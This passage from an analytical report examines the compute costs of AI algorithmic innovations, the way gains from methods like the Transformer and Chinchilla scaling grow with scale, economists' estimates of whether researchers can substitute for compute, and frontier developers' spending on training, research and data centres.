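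The hardware result is less certain than the one for total operations. Barnett's table has no hardware figure for 13 of the innovations, and ten of those 13 took more than 10²² FLOP. Their developers probably used large clusters, so counting only the known cases overstates how often eight chips were enough.

#### Experiments are getting bigger

Among innovations that took a measurable amount of computing, the number of operations per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. Computing performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on computing for each innovation roughly doubled every year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, which costs at least $130,000.

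If the trend continues, the median in 2028 will be 10²⁴ FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. At $2 per H100-hour, that would cost $2.2 million, about the same as a small phase 1 drug trial, though cheaper chips would lower the cost somewhat. A start-up with investors could pay for it, but most university groups could not.

The trend shows what researchers choose to use, which may be more than they need. Barnett compared operations with hardware and found that researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments. The large companies had plenty of chips during the years he studied. His projection is therefore a better guide to the way well-funded developers will work in 2028 than to the smallest budget needed to invent an algorithm.

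#### What the published figures leave out

Barnett could not count the failed ideas that came before each innovation, because papers report only the experiments that researchers chose to publish. If a team has to try ten ideas to find one that works, the total is only $900 if each costs as much as the Transformer, but almost $9 million if each costs as much as multi-token prediction. His estimates also exclude the earlier research each innovation builds on, anything closed laboratories developed in secret, and all of post-training.

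Adopters often have to repeat the work, too. OpenAI researchers introduced a training method called fill-in-the-middle, in which a model learns to supply a missing passage from the text on both sides of it, with experiments that took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. Two years later, DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about $194,000 of computing, to test the method for its own models. Barnett lists that test separately, but for most methods he counts only the first paper. Later confirmation in larger models can cost far more than the original experiments.

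### Methods that help more in larger models

Barnett counts every innovation once, however much it helped. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find out which ones mattered. They began with an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better methods had cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

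They measure a new method's improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10¹⁷, the gain is 10. They measure performance by the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token.

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most of the newer components gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network most language researchers used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can access every earlier token directly. All the changes together gave a gain of a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Some of the improvements evidently overlap, so a team that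 already has one of them gains less from adding another.

Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the model for each token. This brought the total gain to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

#### From LSTMs to Transformers

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and watched how quickly each improved. The smallest had 1.6 million parameters and the largest 29 million, which is tiny by current standards. They fitted the results to a power law:

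loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times the compute reduces the part of the loss above 1.9 by 19% for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM.

The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with size. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach the lowest performance level compared, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the fitted lines gives a gain of about 77 times at the scale at which researchers trained models in 2017, and 352 times at 10²² FLOP, roughly the scale of a typical notable model in 2023. The gain at 10²² FLOP is that large even if developers trained the Transformers with a recipe that later turned out to be poor.

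A method like this is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its advantage over the older method grows with the compute used. Most of the other changes were not scale-dependent. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four later improvements to the Transformer at once, including RMSNorm and SwiGLU, the scaling exponent barely changed.

#### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent change was in how to divide training compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model and little into more text. With 100 times the compute, their formula makes the model about 29 times larger and the text 3.5 times longer. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that both should grow by about the same factor, in this case about ten. They trained a model this way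 and named it Chinchilla.

At small scales the two recipes give similar results. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive gives a gain of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs about $225, and a gain of 3.7 at the 2023 scale.

Gundlach and colleagues can explain a 3,360-fold gain from algorithmic progress. The Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe together account for 88% of it, calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. Everything else the researchers include contributes a combined factor of 2.6, of which mixture-of-experts designs contribute a factor of 2.

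#### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformers tested took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their fitted lines to a scale tens of thousands of times larger, so small errors in slope can greatly change the result. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than they measured, the total gain could be as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×, even with the starting point held fixed. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in all these cases.

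Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap with Transformers, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs. The estimate of 22,000 that they set out to explain is still 6.5 times their total. The difference could come from better data or many minor improvements, or the original estimate could be too high. Parker Whitfill, an MIT researcher, has argued that it could be too high by a factor of about ten because developers with better methods also tended to have more compute.

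Counting operations also undervalues some cheap inventions. FlashAttention and ZeRO make better use of the chips without reducing the number of operations, and RMSNorm makes training more stable. Such methods hardly count toward the 3,360, yet a developer may be unable to train a very large model without them.

Mixture-of-experts designs may also be scale-dependent innovations. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies in which the gain from these designs grows with compute. The gain is 7× at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, so its size is very uncertain. If either study is right, Gundlach and colleagues understate how much progress depends on scale.

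### What a team can learn from small models

The Transformer is the most valuable innovation in this analysis and one of the cheapest on Barnett's list. Its advantage was already large in models that anyone could afford to train, so a small team could have invented it and seen that it worked. The team would have had more trouble seeing how valuable it was. A gain of 8 is a good result, but it does not obviously justify abandoning years of work on LSTMs, and the gain of several hundred appeared only when people trained much bigger models.

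A team working at 10²⁰ FLOP would have had little reason to notice the Chinchilla recipe. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some useful methods might even make small models worse, in which case a team with a small budget would discard them. A small team could also keep a method that does harm at larger scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helps at low compute but hurts at high compute.

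The usual remedy is to test a method at several sizes and see whether its advantage grows or shrinks. This needn't cost much. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. The experiments showed that Transformers and LSTMs improve at different rates, but not whether the total gain at a much larger scale is nearer 500 or 35,000. A company would want a larger test before spending a hundred million dollars on a new design.

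Forethought argues that more compute also makes discoveries easier. If the Transformer had not yet been invented, even a clumsy version tried at today's scale would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, perhaps by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good version. Somebody with a large cluster could therefore find the method with less skill than somebody with one machine, who would have to get the details right to see even a modest advantage. The argument is plausible, but Forethought offers it as a thought experiment, and the inventors of the Transformer did well with eight old chips.

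Small tests may be least useful for reinforcement learning. If a small model almost never solves a problem, training has almost no successes to build on, and a good method looks useless. Forethought expects these methods to depend strongly on scale but knows of no study that measures how their gains change with compute. Barnett leaves out reinforcement learning, as do Gundlach and colleagues, even though it has produced much of the recent progress in language models.

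The developers with the most compute benefit most from a published scale-dependent method. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress they study might amount to only about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP. A small team can therefore give its richest competitors an improvement equivalent to hundreds of times their old training budget, while gaining much less itself.

### Can researchers make up for a lack of computing?

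A team with few chips can try to get more out of them by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas at a smaller scale, stopping bad runs early and writing faster code. Economists and AI researchers also care how far this can go because, if AI systems take over AI research, the supply of researchers could grow enormously while the number of chips stays about the same. Some expect this to cause very rapid progress, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Those who doubt it often argue that the experiments would still need computing power.

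#### A formula for the trade-off

Most of this debate uses a constant-elasticity production function, which economists developed to describe how capital and labour combine:

F = (γ × K^r + (1 − γ) × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

F is the effective amount of research, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. The important term is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

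Suppose a laboratory hires ten times as many researchers and buys no more chips. Give both inputs equal weight and set their starting amounts to 1. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1, and research rises to

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1)^(−1) = 1.8

times its earlier level. If σ is 2, then r is 0.5, and research rises to

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3.16)² = 4.3

times its earlier level. The difference grows as the laboratory hires more people:

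| Elasticity σ | Research with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

By the same formula, a team with as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the compute does 18% as much research if σ is 0.5, and 43% as much if σ is 2. With a hundredth of the compute, it does 2% as much if σ is 0.5, and 30% as much if σ is 2.

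Small groups may do better than these percentages suggest. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that algorithms improve in proportion to the amount of research, F, raised to a power λ of at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 0.5, a team doing 1% as much research as its rival would make 10% as much progress. They do not estimate λ, and nobody has a reliable figure for it in AI research.

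#### Two estimates that disagree

Lacking better estimates, people often borrowed σ from other industries or assumed a value. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), for example, uses a value of 1 and checks how much its conclusions depend on that. Epoch AI has cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Applied to AI research, that value implies that unlimited researchers could speed up progress only about fivefold.

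Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ using data from AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that a company picks the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, so they can estimate σ from how that mix varies with wages and the price of compute. If the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, a company with σ of 2 will use four times as much compute for each researcher, while one with σ of 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much.

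With the formula above, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. When they replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of a leading model, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

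The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper but leading models grew even faster, so an experiment near the size of the largest model costs more than it used to. Companies bought far more compute per researcher over these years. If researchers need operations, companies were switching to an input that got cheaper, but if researchers need large experiments, companies were paying more for something they could not do without.

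A small team is limited mainly by talent if it can learn what it needs from small experiments. But if it needs experiments near the size of the largest models, the minimum cost of taking part rises whenever a rival trains a bigger one.

#### Problems with the estimates

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company and in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later found that final runs take less than half of research computing, which fits badly with that assumption. The assumption also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu admit that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result.

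The estimate of 2.58 has problems of its own. Whitfill and Wu say that if the simpler version were right, adding the size of the leading models to the calculation should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. When they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but the table above shows that outcomes can differ greatly depending on whether σ is just above or just below 1. A company that is growing quickly may also be unable to hire researchers or get chips as fast as it wants, so its mix of the two may not be the cheapest.

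Whitfill himself thinks the existing evidence is weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which he wrote with Ho, argues that figures from a few companies ignore ideas that came from elsewhere. For instance, the residual connections in language models, which let information skip past layers of a network, came largely from research on image recognition. If outsiders supply many of the ideas, we can't tell from the records of four companies how much labour and compute it took to produce those ideas.

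In their middle case, Ho and Whitfill use an elasticity of 1 and give compute a weight of two-thirds, because companies appear to spend about two-thirds of their research money on it. Ten times the researchers would then produce 2.2 times as much research, and ten times the compute would produce 4.6 times as much. The calculation assumes competitive markets, in which each input is paid according to what it contributes.

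Later work does not always mention that the evidence is divided. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to research labour, but Whitfill and Wu's other estimate supports the opposite view.

#### The case that researchers can do more with less

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, argues against the idea that near-frontier experiments are essential to algorithmic progress. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell sharply. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did.

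This reply is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right. Measured progress could have stayed steady because developers kept applying the Transformer at larger scales, even if they were finding fewer good ideas. Forethought's note does not address their study, which appeared later.

Forethought also doubts that factories are a good guide to research. AI researchers can learn something from a very small model, whereas a washing-machine factory cannot learn much by making very small washing machines. The manufacturing estimates mostly describe what happens within a year or so, before companies have reorganised, and they compare firms whose ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two. They also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones, which limits their relevance to a small team that hopes to win on talent. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites,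 the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That is a very small sample, however, and large companies compete for the same people.

Forethought's best guess corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. At the lower end, with equal weights, unlimited researchers could speed up research by at most about 32 times, and this ceiling would hardly affect a team that grew only tenfold. Forethought describes the note as rough, and the estimate depends on judgement about what researchers could do with the chips they have.

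Ho and Whitfill would rather settle the matter by experiment. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what each group invents. They also propose testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A university could afford the smaller versions of these experiments, but testing a method at the largest scale requires paying for a training run of that size.

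## What frontier AI development costs

In 2023, the largest training runs cost tens of millions of dollars each. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of training 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models with the most training compute when it came out. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most expensive, at an estimated $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million.

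These figures cover the final training run alone, and they include only a fraction of what the hardware cost. Chips can do other work once a run is over, so Cottier and colleagues charged each run for the value its hardware lost in the meantime, plus electricity. They assumed that old chips lose value as fast as new ones improve, which leaves a chip worth about 72% of its purchase price after a year. The hardware part of the cost is then roughly

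cost = value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8760) × 0.32

The hardware cost of a training run can be estimated by multiplying the hardware's purchase price by 0.32, the annual rate at which its value falls, and by the fraction of a year the run lasts. Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips, with their servers and network, for $30,000 each and runs them all for 90 days as soon as they arrive. The run costs about $24 million, but the company has to find $300 million to buy the hardware. The gap was wider for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the run.

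On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between them 17%, and electricity about 10%. For GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and two older models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments and research staff. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of this larger total, and electricity only 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough because, for three of the four models, they took the list of contributors from the research paper and assumed that each person had spent between 5% and 80% of their time on the project.

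The cost of a frontier training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at cloud rental prices for the chips, which roughly doubled the costs but gave almost the same growth, 2.5-fold a year.

### Does a training run now cost a billion dollars?

A training cost of $40 million at GPT-4's release in March 2023, growing 2.4-fold a year, would reach about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues therefore forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by then. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected this sooner, saying that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run in 2024.

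Public information about 2024 fits the slower forecast better. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and probably trained it between May and September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. Epoch AI treats the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles, so if the three quantities vary independently, the cost probably lay between $200 million and $750 million.

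Rental prices give estimates about twice as high as Cottier and colleagues' main measure, so the GPT-4.5 figure comparable to their $40 million for GPT-4 is about $200 million. If that cost grows 2.4-fold a year from early 2025, it reaches $1 billion at the start of 2027, as they forecast. With inputs this uncertain, such close agreement is partly luck. The calculation also assumes that the cost of single runs kept growing at the old rate after GPT-4.5, which cannot be confirmed from developers' published budgets. Judging by those budgets, the leading companies can afford a billion-dollar run, since Anthropic spent several times that on research computing in the first half of 2026.

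### The research behind a final run

Denain and Wu put the share of research computing that goes to final runs at between about a tenth and a quarter:

| Company | Spending period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Research dollars per final-run dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
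| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

Before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax had to disclose their computing bills. Denain and Wu compared each bill with the estimated cost of the models the company released over a similar period. That period started one quarter later because developers pay for a model's research months before releasing it. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which is based on press reports.

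They ran the cost formula 50,000 times, each time drawing a new utilisation and a new price per GPU-hour from the plausible ranges. If a developer had disclosed too little about a model's training, the number of operations was drawn as well. All models shared one utilisation and one price in each run, because if the true price was high, it was probably high for every model. Errors of this kind therefore do not cancel out when the models' costs are added together.

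Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide. Much of the uncertainty about MiniMax comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train (a 90% interval). Excluding the final training runs for the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu could not also exclude the research that led to those runs. Z.ai's bill leaves out computing on its own machines, so its true share could be somewhat lower than 12.3%. For OpenAI, the range calculated above for GPT-4.5 alone is 4% to 15% of the $5 billion.

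Even with this uncertainty, the cost of the final run is a poor guide to the total cost. Cottier and colleagues had assumed, based on older models such as GPT-3, that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The ratios in the table are all higher, but they also include spending on basic research and on models that companies will release later or never. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3 covers only the final run.

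A company's total research spending may overstate the minimum cost of developing a leading model, because a company with plenty of money may run experiments it doesn't need. Competitors also pay separately to discover the same things. The minimum therefore lies somewhere between the cost of the final training run and total research spending, but nobody has measured where.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

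On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. It shows the costs more directly than estimates based on chips and press reports. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs, for both research and serving customers, were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. They nearly quadrupled even though Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, a disclosure described in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

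A week later Anthropic added its third-quarter results. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI calculates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in those three months. The filing's figures support this. Anthropic spent $18.808 billion in the first nine months, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, and $8.945 billion in the first six, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. That leaves $9.863 billion for the third quarter, more than for the first two combined.

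| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.43 |
| 2025 | 7.33 |
| First half of 2026 | 8.95 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 9.86 |

The 2025 figure comes from a draft prospectus that Reuters saw, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The 2026 results are unaudited, as Rijo notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

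At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would spend almost $40 billion a year. But about half of the quarter's bill, $5.0 billion, went to computing under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than the same computing under its multi-year contracts. The jump in spending therefore reflects higher prices as well as more chips. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, and that the company blamed the expensive computing for most of its operating loss.

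Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its headcount had grown by about 170% in a year, while its quarterly spending on compute had grown by 382%. Compute spending per employee therefore rose by nearly 80%, to about $1.9 million for the quarter.

OpenAI's costs are less certain because it has put off its own share sale until 2027. Press reports of documents it showed to investors put its 2024 spending at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for running models for users. The reports also mention $1 billion for research compute, spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion as spent in 2024 and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for research. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.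 The documents probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Estimates like this one can be roughly checked against Anthropic's draft prospectus. Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. The total of $6.8 billion was 7% below the $7.33 billion in the prospectus. The same reports implied total expenses of $9.7 billion, 23% below the actual $12.65 billion.

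Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, compared with $6.8 billion in 2024. That is a 2.7-fold increase per year, close to the threefold annual growth that Josh You finds for OpenAI. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year from a smaller base. Both companies' spending is growing faster than the cost of a single training run, which has grown 2.4-fold a year.

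### Research and serving customers

Only part of this money pays for advancing AI. Answering customers' questions uses chips and electricity but usually doesn't improve the model. A developer that wanted only to advance AI could do without customers if it had another source of money.

Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its computing. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Shane Downing estimates the split from other lines in the accounts. Cost of revenue, mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. Free access cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier.

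Similar figures exist for three other companies:

| Company and period | All computing, $ billion | Share for research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 6.8 | 74% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 2.33 | At least 52% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 8.95 | At least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 0.18 | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.19 | 95% |

Research accounts for most of the computing spending in every case, so frontier development is expensive even without the cost of serving customers. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend about $12 billion a year on computing for research, more than four times what DiMasi and colleagues estimated it costs to develop a new drug.

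In the third quarter, though, much of the extra $5.0 billion may have gone to serving customers, because Anthropic buys short-term computing when they want more than its long-term contracts can supply. If so, research costs rose less than the total bill suggests.

Research is also harder to separate from serving when a company uses its own model. In September 2026, according to Financial Express, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. Running the model to write this code takes the same kind of computing as answering a customer, but it counts as research because it helps produce the next model. As developers hand more of their research to AI systems, more of the cost of research will come from running those systems.

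Serving customers contributes to AI progress mainly by paying for research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running Claude, or 66 cents after also subtracting partners' fees and marketing. A year earlier, the corresponding figures were 12 cents and 2 cents. A team without customers has to raise its whole research budget from investors, a government or a parent company.

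### Data centres, chips and power

Frontier AI also requires data centres. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its operating costs at $0.9 billion a year. The up-front cost is roughly that of the two new nuclear reactors at Vogtle, which together cost more than $30 billion. Either reactor could power the data centre, since each produces a little more than a gigawatt.

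Epoch AI's estimate is for a hypothetical data centre that belongs to a large American cloud company and contains only Nvidia's GB200 systems. The total is $8.5 billion a year, which includes a return for investors and spreads the cost of the servers and buildings over their useful lives. Servers account for 60% of the total and electricity for only 7%, or about $590 million. The electricity figure assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, computers drawing 71% of their maximum power, and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads.

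Servers go out of date in a few years, while a reactor can run for decades. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years, and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. An AI data centre is therefore more like a chip factory than a power station, because its owner has to earn the money back before better machines arrive.

Epoch AI has elsewhere estimated a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for everything else. This is comparable to the $38 billion estimate, which is also per gigawatt of server power. Epoch AI also gives a figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which is lower because servers use only part of a facility's power.

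*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a breakdown by Bernstein, an investment research firm, in which mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of total spending. Generators and turbines account for about 6%, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling 4%. Chip manufacturers, memory makers and the suppliers of chip-making machines each receive only 3% to 4%, or $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt.

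This small share helps to explain why AI developers split the cost of chip factories with the makers of phones, laptops and other products. A leading-edge factory costs about $20 billion, so its owner would need orders for 17 to 20 gigawatts of data centres just for sales to match the cost of construction, before any wages, materials or profit.

Memory has become the largest cost in making an AI chip. The processor needs a constant supply of data, which it gets from stacks of fast chips called high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI found that these stacks accounted for 63% of component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. Memory is a much smaller share of a data centre's total cost, partly because a chip's sale price also covers its design and the seller's profit.

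Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026 it projected that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would together soon be investing more than their businesses brought in, and would have to use savings or borrow to cover the difference.

### What a renter pays

A developer can rent chips instead of building any of this. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips cost $300 million to buy. Renting them for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour costs about $43 million. That is nearly twice the $24 million in value that an owner's chips would lose in that time, because the rent also covers the owner's other costs and profit. Renting is considerably more expensive per hour but makes a single run far easier to start, so it suits a team that needs a large cluster for a few months. Like MiniMax, Z.ai relies mainly on rented computing for its research.

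At the largest scale, renting begins to resemble ownership, because data-centre owners ask for long contracts to avoid being left with expensive chips that lose value every month. By early November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Hindustan Times reports that some of these agreements run for up to 20 years. About half of the total, $447.5 billion, falls before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion within twelve months of September 2026, according to CNN Chile.

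Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 whether or not it uses the computing. Its agreement with SpaceXAI could cost up to $120.5 billion, but Tom's Hardware notes that either side can end it with 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027.

Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In mid-November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, which is less than the commitments due within a year.

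Other companies borrow on Anthropic's behalf, too. In a deal called Big Sky, a company set up to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic raised $35 billion in debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed most of it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's example that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop frontier compute from growing. But Anthropic has billions in revenue and the backing of some of the world's richest suppliers. Lenders have much less reason to finance a new team without customers this way.

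A developer that rents chips on a long contract takes on much of the risk of owning them. Amodei has said that Anthropic could go bankrupt if he misjudged how fast demand would grow by a single year. A smaller developer can avoid this risk by renting for a few weeks or months at a time, but it then pays the short-term price, and larger customers may have already reserved the chips.

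## How far a small staff can go, with and without large capital

A small staff can have a large budget, so the cost of computing doesn't determine how many people it takes to advance AI. A small staff might even be an advantage if small groups are better at finding new directions.

### Whether small teams are more original

The best-known evidence that they are comes from Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2019. It covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. The measure of originality is how later authors cite a work. If they cite a paper without the older research it drew on, the paper has displaced that research. If they cite both together, the paper has extended it. The disruption index expresses this as a number between −1 and 1:

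D = (N_F − N_B) ÷ (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the new paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the new paper.

In an earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one member to fifty, on a scale that ranks works against one another. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited 5% of papers, and 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. When Wu and colleagues compared the same scientist's work in teams of different sizes, nearly two-thirds of the effect remained, even after allowing for the subject.

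Government funding seems to have cancelled small teams' advantage in producing disruptive research. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from large government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that reviewers were cautious, or that funded proposals tied teams to their plans. Private investors may be more willing to let a team change direction.

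The main objection is that the index depends on how many references a paper has. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it along with its references, and 120 cite only the references, D is (60 − 20) ÷ 200, or 0.2. If the new paper had ten more references, 20 of the 60 papers also cited one of these, and another 200 papers cited only the added references, D would be (40 − 40) ÷ 400, or zero, even though the discovery is the same.

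Larger teams list more references, so Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as solo authors' lists. Disruption then rose with team size. It also rose under their new measure, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores.

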